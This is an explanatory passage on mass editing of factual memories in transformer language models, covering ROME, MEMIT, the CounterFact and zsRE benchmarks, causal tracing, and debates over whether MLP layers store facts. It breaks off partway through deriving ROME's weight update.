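# Mass editing of factual memories in transformers, and what it shows about where knowledge is stored

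## Facts, transformer layers and how an edit is judged

Knowledge editing, or model editing, changes the factual claims a language model produces by altering some of its weights, the numbers set during training. For example, a model may complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", but after a small calculated change to a few of its weight matrices, it answers "baseball". Mass editing does this for hundreds or thousands of facts. The best-known methods are called locate-then-edit because they first choose a place in the network and then compute a weight change there.

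Two papers from 2022, with four authors in common, set the pattern for editing facts in transformers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) then introduced MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts together. ROME was meant to test an idea about storage, not to be a practical tool. If a small change at one place in the network rewrites a fact, the network may have stored the fact there, but a successful edit does not prove that it did.

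Most of the experiments use open models of 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, because editing requires access to the weights. The results may not carry over to much larger models.

### Why change the weights at all

A language model has no built-in way to update what it learned in training. MEMIT's project page, *Mass Editing Memory in a Transformer* by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, illustrates the problem with three answers from OpenAI's GPT-3. The model correctly placed the star Polaris in Ursa Minor, but it wrongly placed the star Arneb in Aquila instead of Lepus. It also named Mike Pence as the current vice president of the United States, which was out of date.

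Retraining a model from scratch would be far too expensive for a handful of corrections. Fine-tuning, which continues the training on new material, costs less. The usual objection, repeated by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, is that the model often loses abilities it had before, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. This objection is weaker than the editing literature long assumed. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes fine-tuning's poor record to how earlier comparisons implemented it. Fine-tuning is competitive when run in the ordinary way, in small batches over the whole accumulated set of new facts.

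One can also put the new fact in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged, as *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) advocates. *K-Edit* (2025) points out that this changes how the model is used, since some of these systems need a database of corrections, several calls to it for one question, and extra prompts to break the question into parts. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants right answers, but it is of little help in learning how a network holds its facts, because a correction in the prompt leaves the stored version as it was.

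### Facts as triples

Editing methods usually represent a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays the sport, basketball). A template turns the subject and relation into a prompt p(s, r), such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the model should complete with the object. An edit request keeps s and r and supplies a new object. MEMIT accepts a long list of such requests if no two of them conflict. For example, the list can change Jordan's sport to baseball or to professional soccer, but not both.

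Triples are a narrow way to represent knowledge. Each triple has a direction, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" count as two facts and need two edits. Meng and colleagues note that the MEMIT experiments leave out spatial and temporal reasoning, mathematical and linguistic knowledge, and knowledge of how to do things. Much of the world's information also doesn't come as triples. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) criticizes editing methods for still concentrating on triples and overlooking news reports and articles.

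### From the prompt to the prediction

A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This prompt has six: "Michael", "Jordan", "plays", "the", "sport", "of". A rare name may take more tokens than a common one. The last token of the subject, "Jordan", matters most in what follows because it is the first position at which the model has the whole name.

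Each token starts as a vector, its embedding, written $h_t^0$ for the token at position $t$. The vector then passes through a stack of layers: 48 of them in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), 28 in GPT-J (6 billion) and 44 in GPT-NeoX (20 billion). After layer $l$ the token has a hidden state $h_t^l$, and the rule that produces it is an addition:

$$h_t^l = h_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l$$

The term $a_t^l$ comes from attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens:

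$$a_t^l = \mathrm{attn}^l(h_1^{l-1}, \dots, h_t^{l-1})$$

Its inputs stop at position $t$, so a token can draw on what stands before it and never on what comes after. The term $m_t^l$ comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one token at a time:

$$m_t^l = W_{out}^l \, \sigma(u_t^l), \qquad \text{with} \quad u_t^l = W_{in}^l \, \gamma(h_t^{l-1})$$

Here $\gamma$ rescales the hidden state to a standard size. The matrix $W_{in}$ turns it into a longer vector, $u_t^l$, the nonlinearity $\sigma$ suppresses some entries of that vector and lets others through, and $W_{out}$ maps the result back to the length of a hidden state. ROME and MEMIT both change $W_{out}$, which they treat as a memory holding associations between vectors. (The ROME paper writes $W_{fc}$ and $W_{proj}$ for the same two matrices.)

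The MLP equation applies to GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, where attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP runs after attention and takes $a_t^l + h_t^{l-1}$ as input. Editing methods work on both designs.

At "Michael", the hidden state can reflect only that name, which many people share. At "Jordan", attention can bring in the first name, which gives the model enough information to identify the athlete. The model has to respond to the full name rather than to each part separately, because giving "basketball" for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan is no basis for giving it for a "Michael Duncan". From "Jordan" onward, each MLP can add information about the man to the hidden state. The words "plays the sport of" come later in the sentence, so what the layers add at "Jordan" can't depend on the question. At "of", attention can fetch information from "Jordan" and "sport".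 The model then multiplies the final hidden state at "of" by one more matrix to get a probability for every possible next token.

The architecture allows this, but experiments are needed to show whether a trained model really finds the sport at "Jordan", and in which layers. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) tried to reverse-engineer such recall down to single neurons. This is hard, even though an MLP is just two matrix multiplications with a simple function between them.

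Because every layer only adds, the hidden state after layer $L$ is a plain sum:

$$h_t^L = h_t^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} a_t^l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m_t^l$$

Changing $W_{out}$ in one layer changes one term of the sum, and therefore the input of every later layer. The formula doesn't require the new term to replace an old one. A vector that pushes the output strongly enough towards "baseball" could make the model answer "baseball" even if whatever used to produce "basketball" were still in place. This is one reason to be careful about inferring where a fact is stored from a successful edit.

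### Four things to ask of an edit

An edited model must at least answer "baseball" to the original prompt, but a model that gave that answer to every prompt would also pass this test. Researchers therefore test an edited model in four ways, and the table gives one prompt for each. The last column shows the scores that Meng and colleagues measured for GPT-J on the CounterFact test set before any editing.

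| Criterion | Prompt after the edit | Success | Unedited GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" | baseball | 15.2% |
| Generalization | "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" | baseball | 17.7% |
| Specificity | "What sport does Kobe Bryant play?" | basketball, as before | 83.5% |
| Fluency | "Michael Jordan is incredible at" | varied, readable text | 622.4 (entropy score) |

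Efficacy and generalization trade off against specificity. A weak edit may change the answer to only one wording of a prompt, while an edit that is too strong also makes the model describe Kobe Bryant as a baseball player. The ROME and MEMIT papers combine the three percentages into a single score using their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest of them, so that a method can't score well by sacrificing one quality for another. Unedited GPT-J averages 38.8 on the three, but its harmonic mean is only 22.4.

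The column also shows that the model's specificity was about 83.5 before editing. A perfectly harmless edit would leave it there, so a score in the high seventies is a smaller loss than it appears.

Fluency needs a different kind of measure, since free text has no single right answer. Badly edited models tend to repeat themselves ("baseball baseball baseball baseball"), so the test counts how varied the word sequences are. With $f_2$ and $f_3$ for the relative frequencies of two-word and three-word sequences in the generated text, the MEMIT paper defines generation entropy as

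$$GE = -\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\sum_k f_2(k)\log_2 f_2(k) + \tfrac{4}{3}\sum_k f_3(k)\log_2 f_3(k)\right)$$

A text that only repeats the word "baseball" has one distinct two-word sequence and one distinct three-word sequence, each with a relative frequency of 1, so its entropy is zero. But high entropy doesn't guarantee good prose. Meng and colleagues asked fifteen volunteers to compare passages, and the volunteers noticed a loss of fluency after ROME edits, which the entropy score had not shown.

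A companion measure, the reference score, measures how well free text about the subject fits the new fact by comparing its vocabulary with that of Wikipedia articles on things that really have the new property. Distinctive words get more weight. After the Jordan edit, passages about him should start to resemble articles about baseball players.

### CounterFact and zsRE

Most published numbers come from two test sets. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for the ROME paper, holds 21,919 records, each specifying a false statement to write into the model. They started from true triples in ParaRel, a collection of facts with several hand-written phrasings for each relation, and replaced the object with another that occurs with the same relation, so a city or sport is replaced with another of the same kind. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, and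 another changes Percy Snow's position from linebacker to goaltender.

Each record has two rephrased prompts to test generalization. Some of them begin with an irrelevant sentence, such as "It is found in the Indomalayan realm", followed by the prompt about Percy Snow's position. Another ten prompts test specificity, using other subjects that share the old object, such as other institutions with headquarters in Ankara or other linebackers. These subjects were chosen because their vectors inside the model are similar to the edited subject's, which makes them the most likely to change by accident.

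CounterFact scores an edit by a contest between two answers. Write $o^*$ for the new object, $o^c$ for the correct old one, $P$ for the edited model's probabilities, and $s_n$ for a neighbouring subject. Then

- efficacy is the share of edits with $P[o^* \mid p(s,r)] > P[o^c \mid p(s,r)]$;
- generalization is the share of rephrased prompts for which the same inequality holds;
- specificity is the share of neighbour prompts with $P[o^c \mid p(s_n,r)] > P[o^* \mid p(s_n,r)]$.

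zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is older. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, attached natural-language questions to relations in order to train systems that pull facts out of text, and editing researchers later took the questions over. A typical record asks "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", gives the true answer, 1958, and adds a rephrased question. The rule for success is stricter. The right answer has to be the model's top prediction:

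$$o = \arg\max_x P[x \mid p(s,r)]$$

Suppose an edit is meant to change a model's answer from "basketball" to "baseball", and the edited model gives "golf" a probability of 50%, "baseball" 30% and "basketball" 10%. The edit succeeds under CounterFact's rule, which only requires baseball to be more probable than basketball, but fails under zsRE's rule, which requires baseball to be the most probable answer. Efficacy figures from the two sets are therefore not comparable, and a high figure on CounterFact does not show that the model would usually give the new answer.

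zsRE is the weaker of the two tests of specificity because its control question comes from a randomly chosen record. The entry for the Panzer 58, a tank, is paired with a question about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended, and an edit about the tank would be unlikely to change the model's answer to that.

Editing methods are tested with false facts because, when a fact is true, the model might have given the right answer without the edit. Unedited GPT-J already answers 26.4% of the zsRE prompts correctly, and for many others the right answer may have been a close second that needed only a small change to come first. A false statement that the model rated as unlikely beforehand makes the edit's effect easier to identify. If the edited model places Gazi University in Glasgow, even when the prompt is reworded, the edit must have supplied Glasgow. The test is still imperfect, since GPT-J prefers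 the false object in 15.2% of cases without any edit. It also differs from real updating, because a false fact contradicts everything else the model has learned about the subject, whereas a real update is often consistent with other facts.

### All at once or one after another

Ten thousand facts can enter a model in more than one way. In batch editing, the method takes all of them together and computes one joint change to the original weights. In sequential editing the facts arrive over time. Liu and colleagues define it by a recursive rule:

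$$W_{i+1} = f(W_i, k_{i+1}, v_{i+1})$$

$W_i$ is the weight matrix after $i$ edits, $f$ is the editing method, and the vectors $k_{i+1}$ and $v_{i+1}$ encode the next fact. Each edit starts from a matrix that earlier edits have altered, and nothing in the rule itself protects those earlier edits. ROME handles one fact per calculation, so it has to work through a long list in sequence. MEMIT can handle the whole list at once, and Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) note in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* that people commonly regard this as the main difference between the two.

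Many experiments mix the regimes. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) calls this sequential-batched editing and tests batches of 1 to 4,096 facts. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) edits 10 facts per step for 500 steps, for a total of 5,000. A claim that a method "handles 5,000 edits" is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the batch size. This matters because a method that can edit thousands of facts in one batch can ruin the model when it edits the same facts one at a time.

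Sequential editing is closer to how facts change in the world, but it is harder to score because an edit that passes every test at first may be lost after a hundred more edits. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) therefore edits the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3-8b in batches of 20 and retests every earlier batch after each new one.

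## How researchers locate the recall of a fact inside the network

To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a model the size of GPT-2 XL computes several hundred hidden states, one for each token at each layer. Causal tracing identifies which of these states matter for the answer. Meng and colleagues introduced it in the ROME paper, adapting causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. They damage the model's representation of the subject so that it loses the answer, restore individual hidden states to their undamaged values, and measure how much the probability of the answer recovers.

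### Three runs of one prompt

In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers record every hidden state $h_t^l$.

In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embedding of each subject token, here the tokens of "The Space Needle", before the first layer:

$$h_t^0 := h_t^0 + \epsilon$$

The noise $\epsilon$ is Gaussian, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. The words "is in downtown" stay intact, so the prompt still indicates what kind of fact is needed but no longer contains a usable subject. This makes "Seattle" much less likely.

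The third run starts from the same noisy embeddings, but at one token and layer the researchers replace the hidden state with the one recorded in the clean run. They then let the remaining layers compute as usual. They repeat this for every pair of token and layer, which gives a grid of results for each prompt.

Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the correct object in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_t^l}[o]$ for its probability when one state is clean and the subject is still noisy. The total effect is what the noise costs, and the indirect effect is what one state brings back:

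$$TE = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

$$IE = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_t^l}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Both effects are differences between probabilities, so they are measured in percentage points. A high indirect effect means that this one vector carries enough information about the subject for the later layers to produce the answer, even though the vectors around it are damaged.

### An early site and a late site

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. The model gave the correct token an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run. The average total effect was 18.6 points. Restoring the hidden state at layer 15 of the last subject token recovered 8.7 points on average, almost half of the loss, from a single vector. (The paper's appendix puts the restored probability at that point at 15.0%, which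 would make the effect about 6.5 points. The two figures don't agree.)

The grid has a second region of strong effects, in the last layers at the last token of the prompt. This late site is expected, because the model computes its prediction from the final hidden state at that token, so restoring that state must bring back the original answer in full. The unexpected finding was the early site, at the end of the subject's name. Restoring the hidden state there brings back much of the probability of "Seattle", even though that state comes before "is in downtown".

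To measure the effects of MLPs and attention separately, the researchers restored the outputs of one or the other instead of whole hidden states. At the last subject token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points, while the attention effect was 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention had the larger effect.

These two figures come from restoring ten consecutive layers together, more than a fifth of the network's depth. When Meng and colleagues restored the output of just one MLP or one attention module, the effect was generally negligible. They concluded that the decisive information accumulates over several layers. So although restoring a whole hidden state has its strongest average effect at layer 15, no single MLP at or near that layer supplies the fact by itself.

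Individual prompts also vary a good deal around the averages. For "Windows Media Player", restoring states at "Windows" recovered the manufacturer, while restoring them at the end of the name had little effect. The model's answer for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric depended on "Mitsubishi", and its answer for where Madame de Montesson died depended mainly on "Madame", which looks more like a guess from a French title than recall of a fact about her. In one low-confidence case, no part of the subject's name was decisive, and the model seemed to guess from the word "performing" that the person played the piano. All of these prompts count as known facts in the sample because the model completed them correctly.

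### Freezing the MLPs

Restoring a clean hidden state changes everything the model computes from it, including the outputs of all later MLPs at the same token. Meng and colleagues therefore tested whether the effect depends on those MLPs. They recorded the MLP outputs at the subject token in the corrupted run, then held them at those values while restoring a clean state at an earlier layer. The clean state could still reach later layers through the residual connections, and attention at later tokens could still read it, but it could no longer change the MLP outputs at the subject token.

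With the MLPs frozen, the restored state lost its effect in the lowest layers but kept most of it in the higher ones. Freezing attention instead produced no such transition. A natural reading is that a clean state in a low layer identifies the Space Needle but doesn't yet contain its location, which the MLPs above it have to add. By the higher layers, the hidden state already contains the location, so further MLPs have little to add.

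For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues used the same test to decide which layers to edit. They traced 501 facts in GPT-J and compared the indirect effect of each hidden state at the last subject token with and without frozen MLPs:

$$\text{gap}_l = IE(h^l) - IE_{\text{MLPs frozen}}(h^l)$$

The gap was large in the lower layers and shrank after layer 8, so the researchers chose layers 3 to 8, where it was largest. Since a clean state at layer $l$ affects only what comes after it, the gap at one layer measures the combined contribution of all later MLPs. The result is therefore good evidence that MLPs beyond layer 8 add little at this token, but weaker evidence about how much each of layers 3 to 8 contributes.

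### The hypothesis about storage

Meng and colleagues based their localized factual association hypothesis on the traces in GPT-2 XL. They proposed that, at the end of a subject's name, each MLP in the middle layers takes in a vector that represents the subject and outputs a vector with memorized properties of that subject. These outputs add up from layer to layer, and attention in the higher layers copies the sum to the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

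They also conjectured that the middle layers are interchangeable, so that any one of their MLPs could store any fact equally well. They based this on an earlier finding that swapping the order of a transformer's layers changes its behaviour very little. The conjecture is about where a fact could be stored, while their tracing suggests that training spreads the relevant computation over several layers, since a single MLP restored so little. Both can be true, which is another reason not to infer from a successful edit where the original fact was stored.

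Causal tracing measures activations, the vectors that a model computes for one prompt and then discards. A stored fact has to be in the weights, because only the weights persist between prompts, and tracing neither changes nor examines them. A restored state at layer 15 contains the sum of everything that the layers below have added, so its effect doesn't identify the matrix that supplied "Seattle". The freezing test narrows the search by showing that the MLPs' outputs are needed, but an MLP could be needed because it reshapes information from elsewhere into a form that later layers can use. Meng and colleagues designed ROME to test the hypothesis that MLP weights store facts. Whether tracing predicts which layers are good to edit is a separate question.

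### MLPs as key-value memories

The idea that MLPs hold memories came from earlier work. In 2021 Geva, Schuster and colleagues published *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, which starts from a simple way of rewriting what an MLP computes. Let $x$ be the input to the MLP, $w_i$ the $i$-th row of $W_{in}$, and $v_i$ the $i$-th column of $W_{out}$. Then

$$m = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x) = \sum_i \sigma(w_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

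Each term in the sum belongs to one neuron. The row $w_i$ determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the column $v_i$ is what the neuron adds to the hidden state when it is active. In this view, the rows act as keys and the columns as values. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2021 study found individual keys that responded to shallow, human-recognizable patterns, such as periods of time ending with the letter "a". The corresponding values then shifted the next-token probabilities.

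ROME and MEMIT use a different version of this idea. They treat the whole vector entering $W_{out}$ as one key and the whole vector leaving it as one value. A memory is then a pattern over thousands of neurons, and no single neuron needs to represent anything. Researchers can therefore work with the matrix using ordinary linear algebra, but evidence about single neurons doesn't directly confirm or refute this version.

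Dai, Dong and colleagues took the per-neuron view much further in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022). They argued that a relational fact depends on a handful of neurons, between two and five, mostly in the topmost layers. To find them, they scored each neuron by an integral of gradients. If $\bar n$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P(n)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the activation is set to $n$, the score is

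$$\alpha = \bar n \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\beta \bar n)}{\partial n}\, d\beta = P(\bar n) - P(0)$$

The second equality follows because only one neuron varies. The score is therefore how much the probability of the correct answer falls if this neuron is switched off. Dai and colleagues then switched off the high-scoring neurons, and that probability fell. This was almost guaranteed, since they had selected the neurons for this effect. Their finding that other tokens' probabilities remained largely unaffected is more informative.

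Niu and colleagues tested the claim by running the same kind of search on grammar. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in whether a determiner agrees with its noun, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, the search found two neurons, one for the singular and one for the plural. It found the plural neuron for every combination of noun and determiner with "these" or "those". By the usual measures, grammatical agreement was about as localized as the facts were, and in the same top layers. The number of neurons was small partly because Niu and colleagues, following the earlier procedure, adjusted a threshold until between two and five remained.

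Finding a few responsible neurons is poor evidence of stored *knowledge*, because the same search also finds neurons responsible for the choice between "this" and "these". An MLP could still be a memory that holds grammatical patterns as well as facts. Switching off the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, a word that is grammatical with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often accompanies a plural. The neuron seems to reflect which words occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

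The small size of the effect is more damaging. Suppressing the grammar neurons changed the probabilities, but it reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and the wrong form. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the test set. If most answers stay the same when the neurons that supposedly contain them are suppressed, much of what produces those answers must lie elsewhere. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. How different these are depends partly on how strictly one defines knowledge, but under any definition the low success rates count against the claim that two to five neurons store a fact.

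They also repeated causal tracing on grammatical prompts, and the separation between an early and a late site disappeared. They report that many traces of individual facts also lack this separation. An average over 1,000 facts can show two clear sites even when many of the individual traces don't.

### From the subject to the answer

If the MLPs add facts about the Space Needle at the end of its name, something still has to select the city from those facts and move it to the end of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines this step in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 CounterFact prompts for each model. Causal tracing tests whether restoring a state is enough to bring the answer back, whereas Geva and colleagues removed parts of the computation and tested whether the model could still answer.

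Researchers first blocked attention between chosen tokens in a range of layers, so that one token couldn't get information directly from another there. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words of the prompt reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. The last token appears to receive the question ("is in downtown") first and the information about the subject afterwards.

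Geva and colleagues then examined what the subject's vector contains at that point. They multiplied it by the matrix that normally turns the final hidden state into predictions, and read off the 50 highest-ranking tokens. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured the share of the 50 tokens that occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to almost 50% at the last subject token, far higher than at other positions. For the average of the subject's input embeddings, the share was only 4.1%, so the layers must have added most of these associations.

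Setting the outputs of early MLPs at this token to zero, ten layers at a time, reduced the share by about 88%. Doing the same with attention reduced it by less than 30%. This agrees with the ROME paper that MLPs are important, but suggests that layers below the middle range matter too. However, the measure counts related words whether or not they reflect facts about the subject. For "Sukarno", the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

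The correct answer was usually far from the top of this list. Its average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000 out of some 50,000 tokens. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer then added a vector at the last token whose top-ranking word was the model's eventual answer. MLPs did this for 31.3% of the prompts. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers an early version of the subject's vector, from before the MLPs had enriched it, attention extracted the answer up to 50% less often.

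So recall has roughly three steps: early and middle MLPs enrich the subject's vector, information about the question reaches the last token, and attention there extracts the matching attribute. This account is more detailed than the one from causal tracing. Geva and colleagues also examined the weights of the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, and found that some heads link subjects directly to attributes. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% of those in GPT-J, at least one head's weights mapped a token of the subject's name to the answer. These mappings were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL, mostly in the upper half of the network. They complicate the claim about storage, because the ROME paper hypothesized that attention only copies what the MLPs have retrieved.

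The analysis of the attention heads is approximate because it applies their weights to plain token embeddings rather than the enriched vectors they receive in practice. It still provides direct evidence from the weights, which causal tracing doesn't, and it suggests that part of a fact may be stored in matrices that ROME and MEMIT don't edit.

### Noise, windows and the choice of measure

How localized a fact appears in causal tracing depends partly on the settings researchers choose. When Meng and colleagues used noise with one standard deviation instead of three, it barely lowered the probability of the correct answer, so there was little to restore. They found smaller effects in a similar pattern when they used other kinds of noise, such as noise with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings, and when they also damaged the token after the subject. The latter test rules out the possibility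 that the last subject token stands out only because it is the last one damaged.

All of these variants still use random noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with replacing the subject of the prompt. For example, they swapped the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, so the model reads "The Colosseum is in" and predicts Rome. They built 145 pairs of prompts for GPT-2 XL and restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, five layers at a time. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16 that was barely noticeable with swapped subjects. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

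Zhang and Nanda's explanation is that noisy embeddings are unlike any input the model was trained on, so they may disrupt its workings as well as hide the subject. They found signs of this in a different task, where GPT-2 small has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads normally put 58% of their attention on the correct name. When the researchers exchanged the names, the heads kept the same pattern with the roles reversed. When they added noise instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%, and restoring the components that normally guide these heads did not correct the split.

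Adding noise and swapping the subject may also measure different things. Noise removes everything about the Eiffel Tower, including the fact that it is a landmark in a European city. A swap with the Colosseum leaves much of that information in place, so a restored state has less to add. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping where possible, but they don't claim that the results with noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak.

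Window size has a similar influence. If MLPs contributed independently, the effect of restoring several together would equal the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda found that the joint effect at its peak was 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as that sum for windows of three, five and ten layers. Restored layers may work together, or they may keep damaged information from passing through the window. Either way, a wide window makes a weak concentration look stronger. When MLPs were restored one at a time, the peak at layer 15 was faint.

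Even the importance of the last subject token depends on the measure. Causal tracing measures changes in the probability of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda also used the logit difference, which compares the raw scores of two answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", before the model converts them into probabilities. They divided the summed effects at the last subject token by those at the middle subject tokens. When they corrupted the subject with noise, the ratio was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for the logit difference, so the middle tokens mattered more by the second measure. When they swapped in a different subject, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22. A likely reason for the gap between the measures is that moderately raising a very low score adds almost nothing to the probability, so only the strongest contributions show up in it.

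More recent studies have mostly kept the original settings. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. It uses the same noise of three standard deviations, and it restores the same windows of ten layers because restoring a single layer has too little effect to measure. Recall in these models was more spread out over layers and positions, and lower confidence in the answers did not explain the difference.

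*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) does vary the noise. It studies mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative MLPs ("experts") and uses only a few of them for any token. After tracing had selected one expert in layer 44 of Qwen3, the researchers changed the strength of the noise while keeping that expert fixed. Such a check can show whether the chosen expert still has an effect under stronger or weaker noise, but not whether tracing would have selected a different expert at another noise level. Anyone using causal tracing to decide where to edit needs to know the latter.

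### Do other models recall facts in the same way?

The ROME paper reports similar traces for models from GPT-2 Medium to GPT-NeoX, though the peaks are in different layers. These models all belong to the GPT family or closely follow its design. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 17 models of up to 14 billion parameters, including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, using 100 correctly answered prompts for each.

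When they restored single components, GPT-2 XL and a small Llama model showed the familiar strong effects in early MLPs. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention at the last subject token also had a strong effect. They then ran a version of the freezing test on the layers where the effects were most concentrated. The table gives the share of the indirect effect that disappeared.

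| Model | MLPs frozen | Attention frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 69.5% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 89.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) | 83.6% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen (1.5 billion) | 83.6% | −0.1% |

The two tests give conflicting results for Qwen. Restoring components suggests that attention is responsible, but freezing attention makes almost no difference, while freezing the MLPs removes most of the effect. Choe and colleagues blamed the freezing test, since information can bypass a frozen attention layer. In a third experiment, they set the outputs of attention or MLPs to zero over five consecutive layers and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were still related to the subject. Zeroing early attention in Qwen lowered the count substantially. They conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention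 layers and that editing methods should target those layers.

Another explanation comes from the MEMIT paper, which reports a similar pattern in GPT-J. That model also showed strong effects in its earliest attention layers, and freezing attention there also changed nothing. Meng and colleagues took this to mean that early attention puts the subject's name together from its tokens, and that the MLPs then recall the fact. The same account would fit Qwen. Without early attention, the last token of "Mitsubishi Electric" contains only "Electric", and no MLP could find the right company from that, wherever the facts about it are stored. Blocking attention could therefore make recall fail either by removing the fact or by preventing the name from being put together, and the experiment doesn't show which.

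The third experiment also gave inconsistent results within the Llama family. Blocking early MLPs did the most damage in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas blocking early attention did the most in Llama-3.2-3B, even though restoring attention at that position had shown no clear effect.

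## Writing one fact into a weight matrix

ROME changes one matrix, the $W_{out}$ of a single middle layer. Meng and colleagues reasoned that if this matrix works as a memory, they should be able to add an entry to it, such as a false location for the Space Needle, and leave the other entries almost unchanged. They calculated the change using a model of memory from the early 1970s. Here $W$ is the matrix, $k$ is a vector that enters it (a key), and $v$ is the vector that leaves it (a value).

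### A matrix as a memory

Multiplying a vector by a matrix gives another vector, so a matrix can link keys to values. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, built such a memory by adding up one product for each pair:

$$M = c\sum_p v_p k_p^T$$

Each product $v_p k_p^T$ is a matrix of the same size as $M$, and $c$ is a constant. Multiplying $M$ by one of the stored keys, $k_r$, gives

$$M k_r = c\,\|k_r\|^2\, v_r + c\sum_{p \neq r} (k_p \cdot k_r)\, v_p$$

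The first term is the right value, apart from its scale. The sum after it, which Kohonen called crosstalk, mixes the other values into the answer to the extent that their keys overlap with $k_r$. If all keys are orthogonal (at right angles to each other), the crosstalk vanishes, and if they are also equally long, a suitable $c$ makes recall exact.

Each pair is stored across many entries of $M$, and those entries also store other pairs. Kohonen simulated a memory for two patterns on a grid of 140 points, for which the full matrix would have 19,600 entries. He used only 4,000 memory elements with random connections, and part of a pattern was still enough to recover most of the whole pattern. If $W_{out}$ is a memory of this type, each fact is spread over many entries that also store other facts.

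The keys in a language model are far from orthogonal, since similar subjects have similar vectors. A better memory for such keys minimizes the total squared error over all the pairs. With the keys as the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values as the columns of $V$, the best $W$ minimizes $\|WK - V\|^2$, which requires

$$W K K^T = V K^T$$

This memory recalls every value exactly if no key is a weighted sum of the others. When the keys outnumber the components in each key, exact recall is usually impossible, and $W$ instead minimizes the total squared error. Meng and colleagues treated $W_{out}$ as this kind of least-squares memory, called a linear associative memory, and credited the idea to Kohonen and Anderson, who both published in 1972.

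### Deriving the update

To add a new pair $(k_*, v_*)$, ROME looks for a matrix $\hat W$ that fits the new pair exactly and, among all the matrices that do so, has the smallest error on the old pairs:

$$\text{minimize } \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach the constraint to the error with a vector of multipliers, $\Lambda$:

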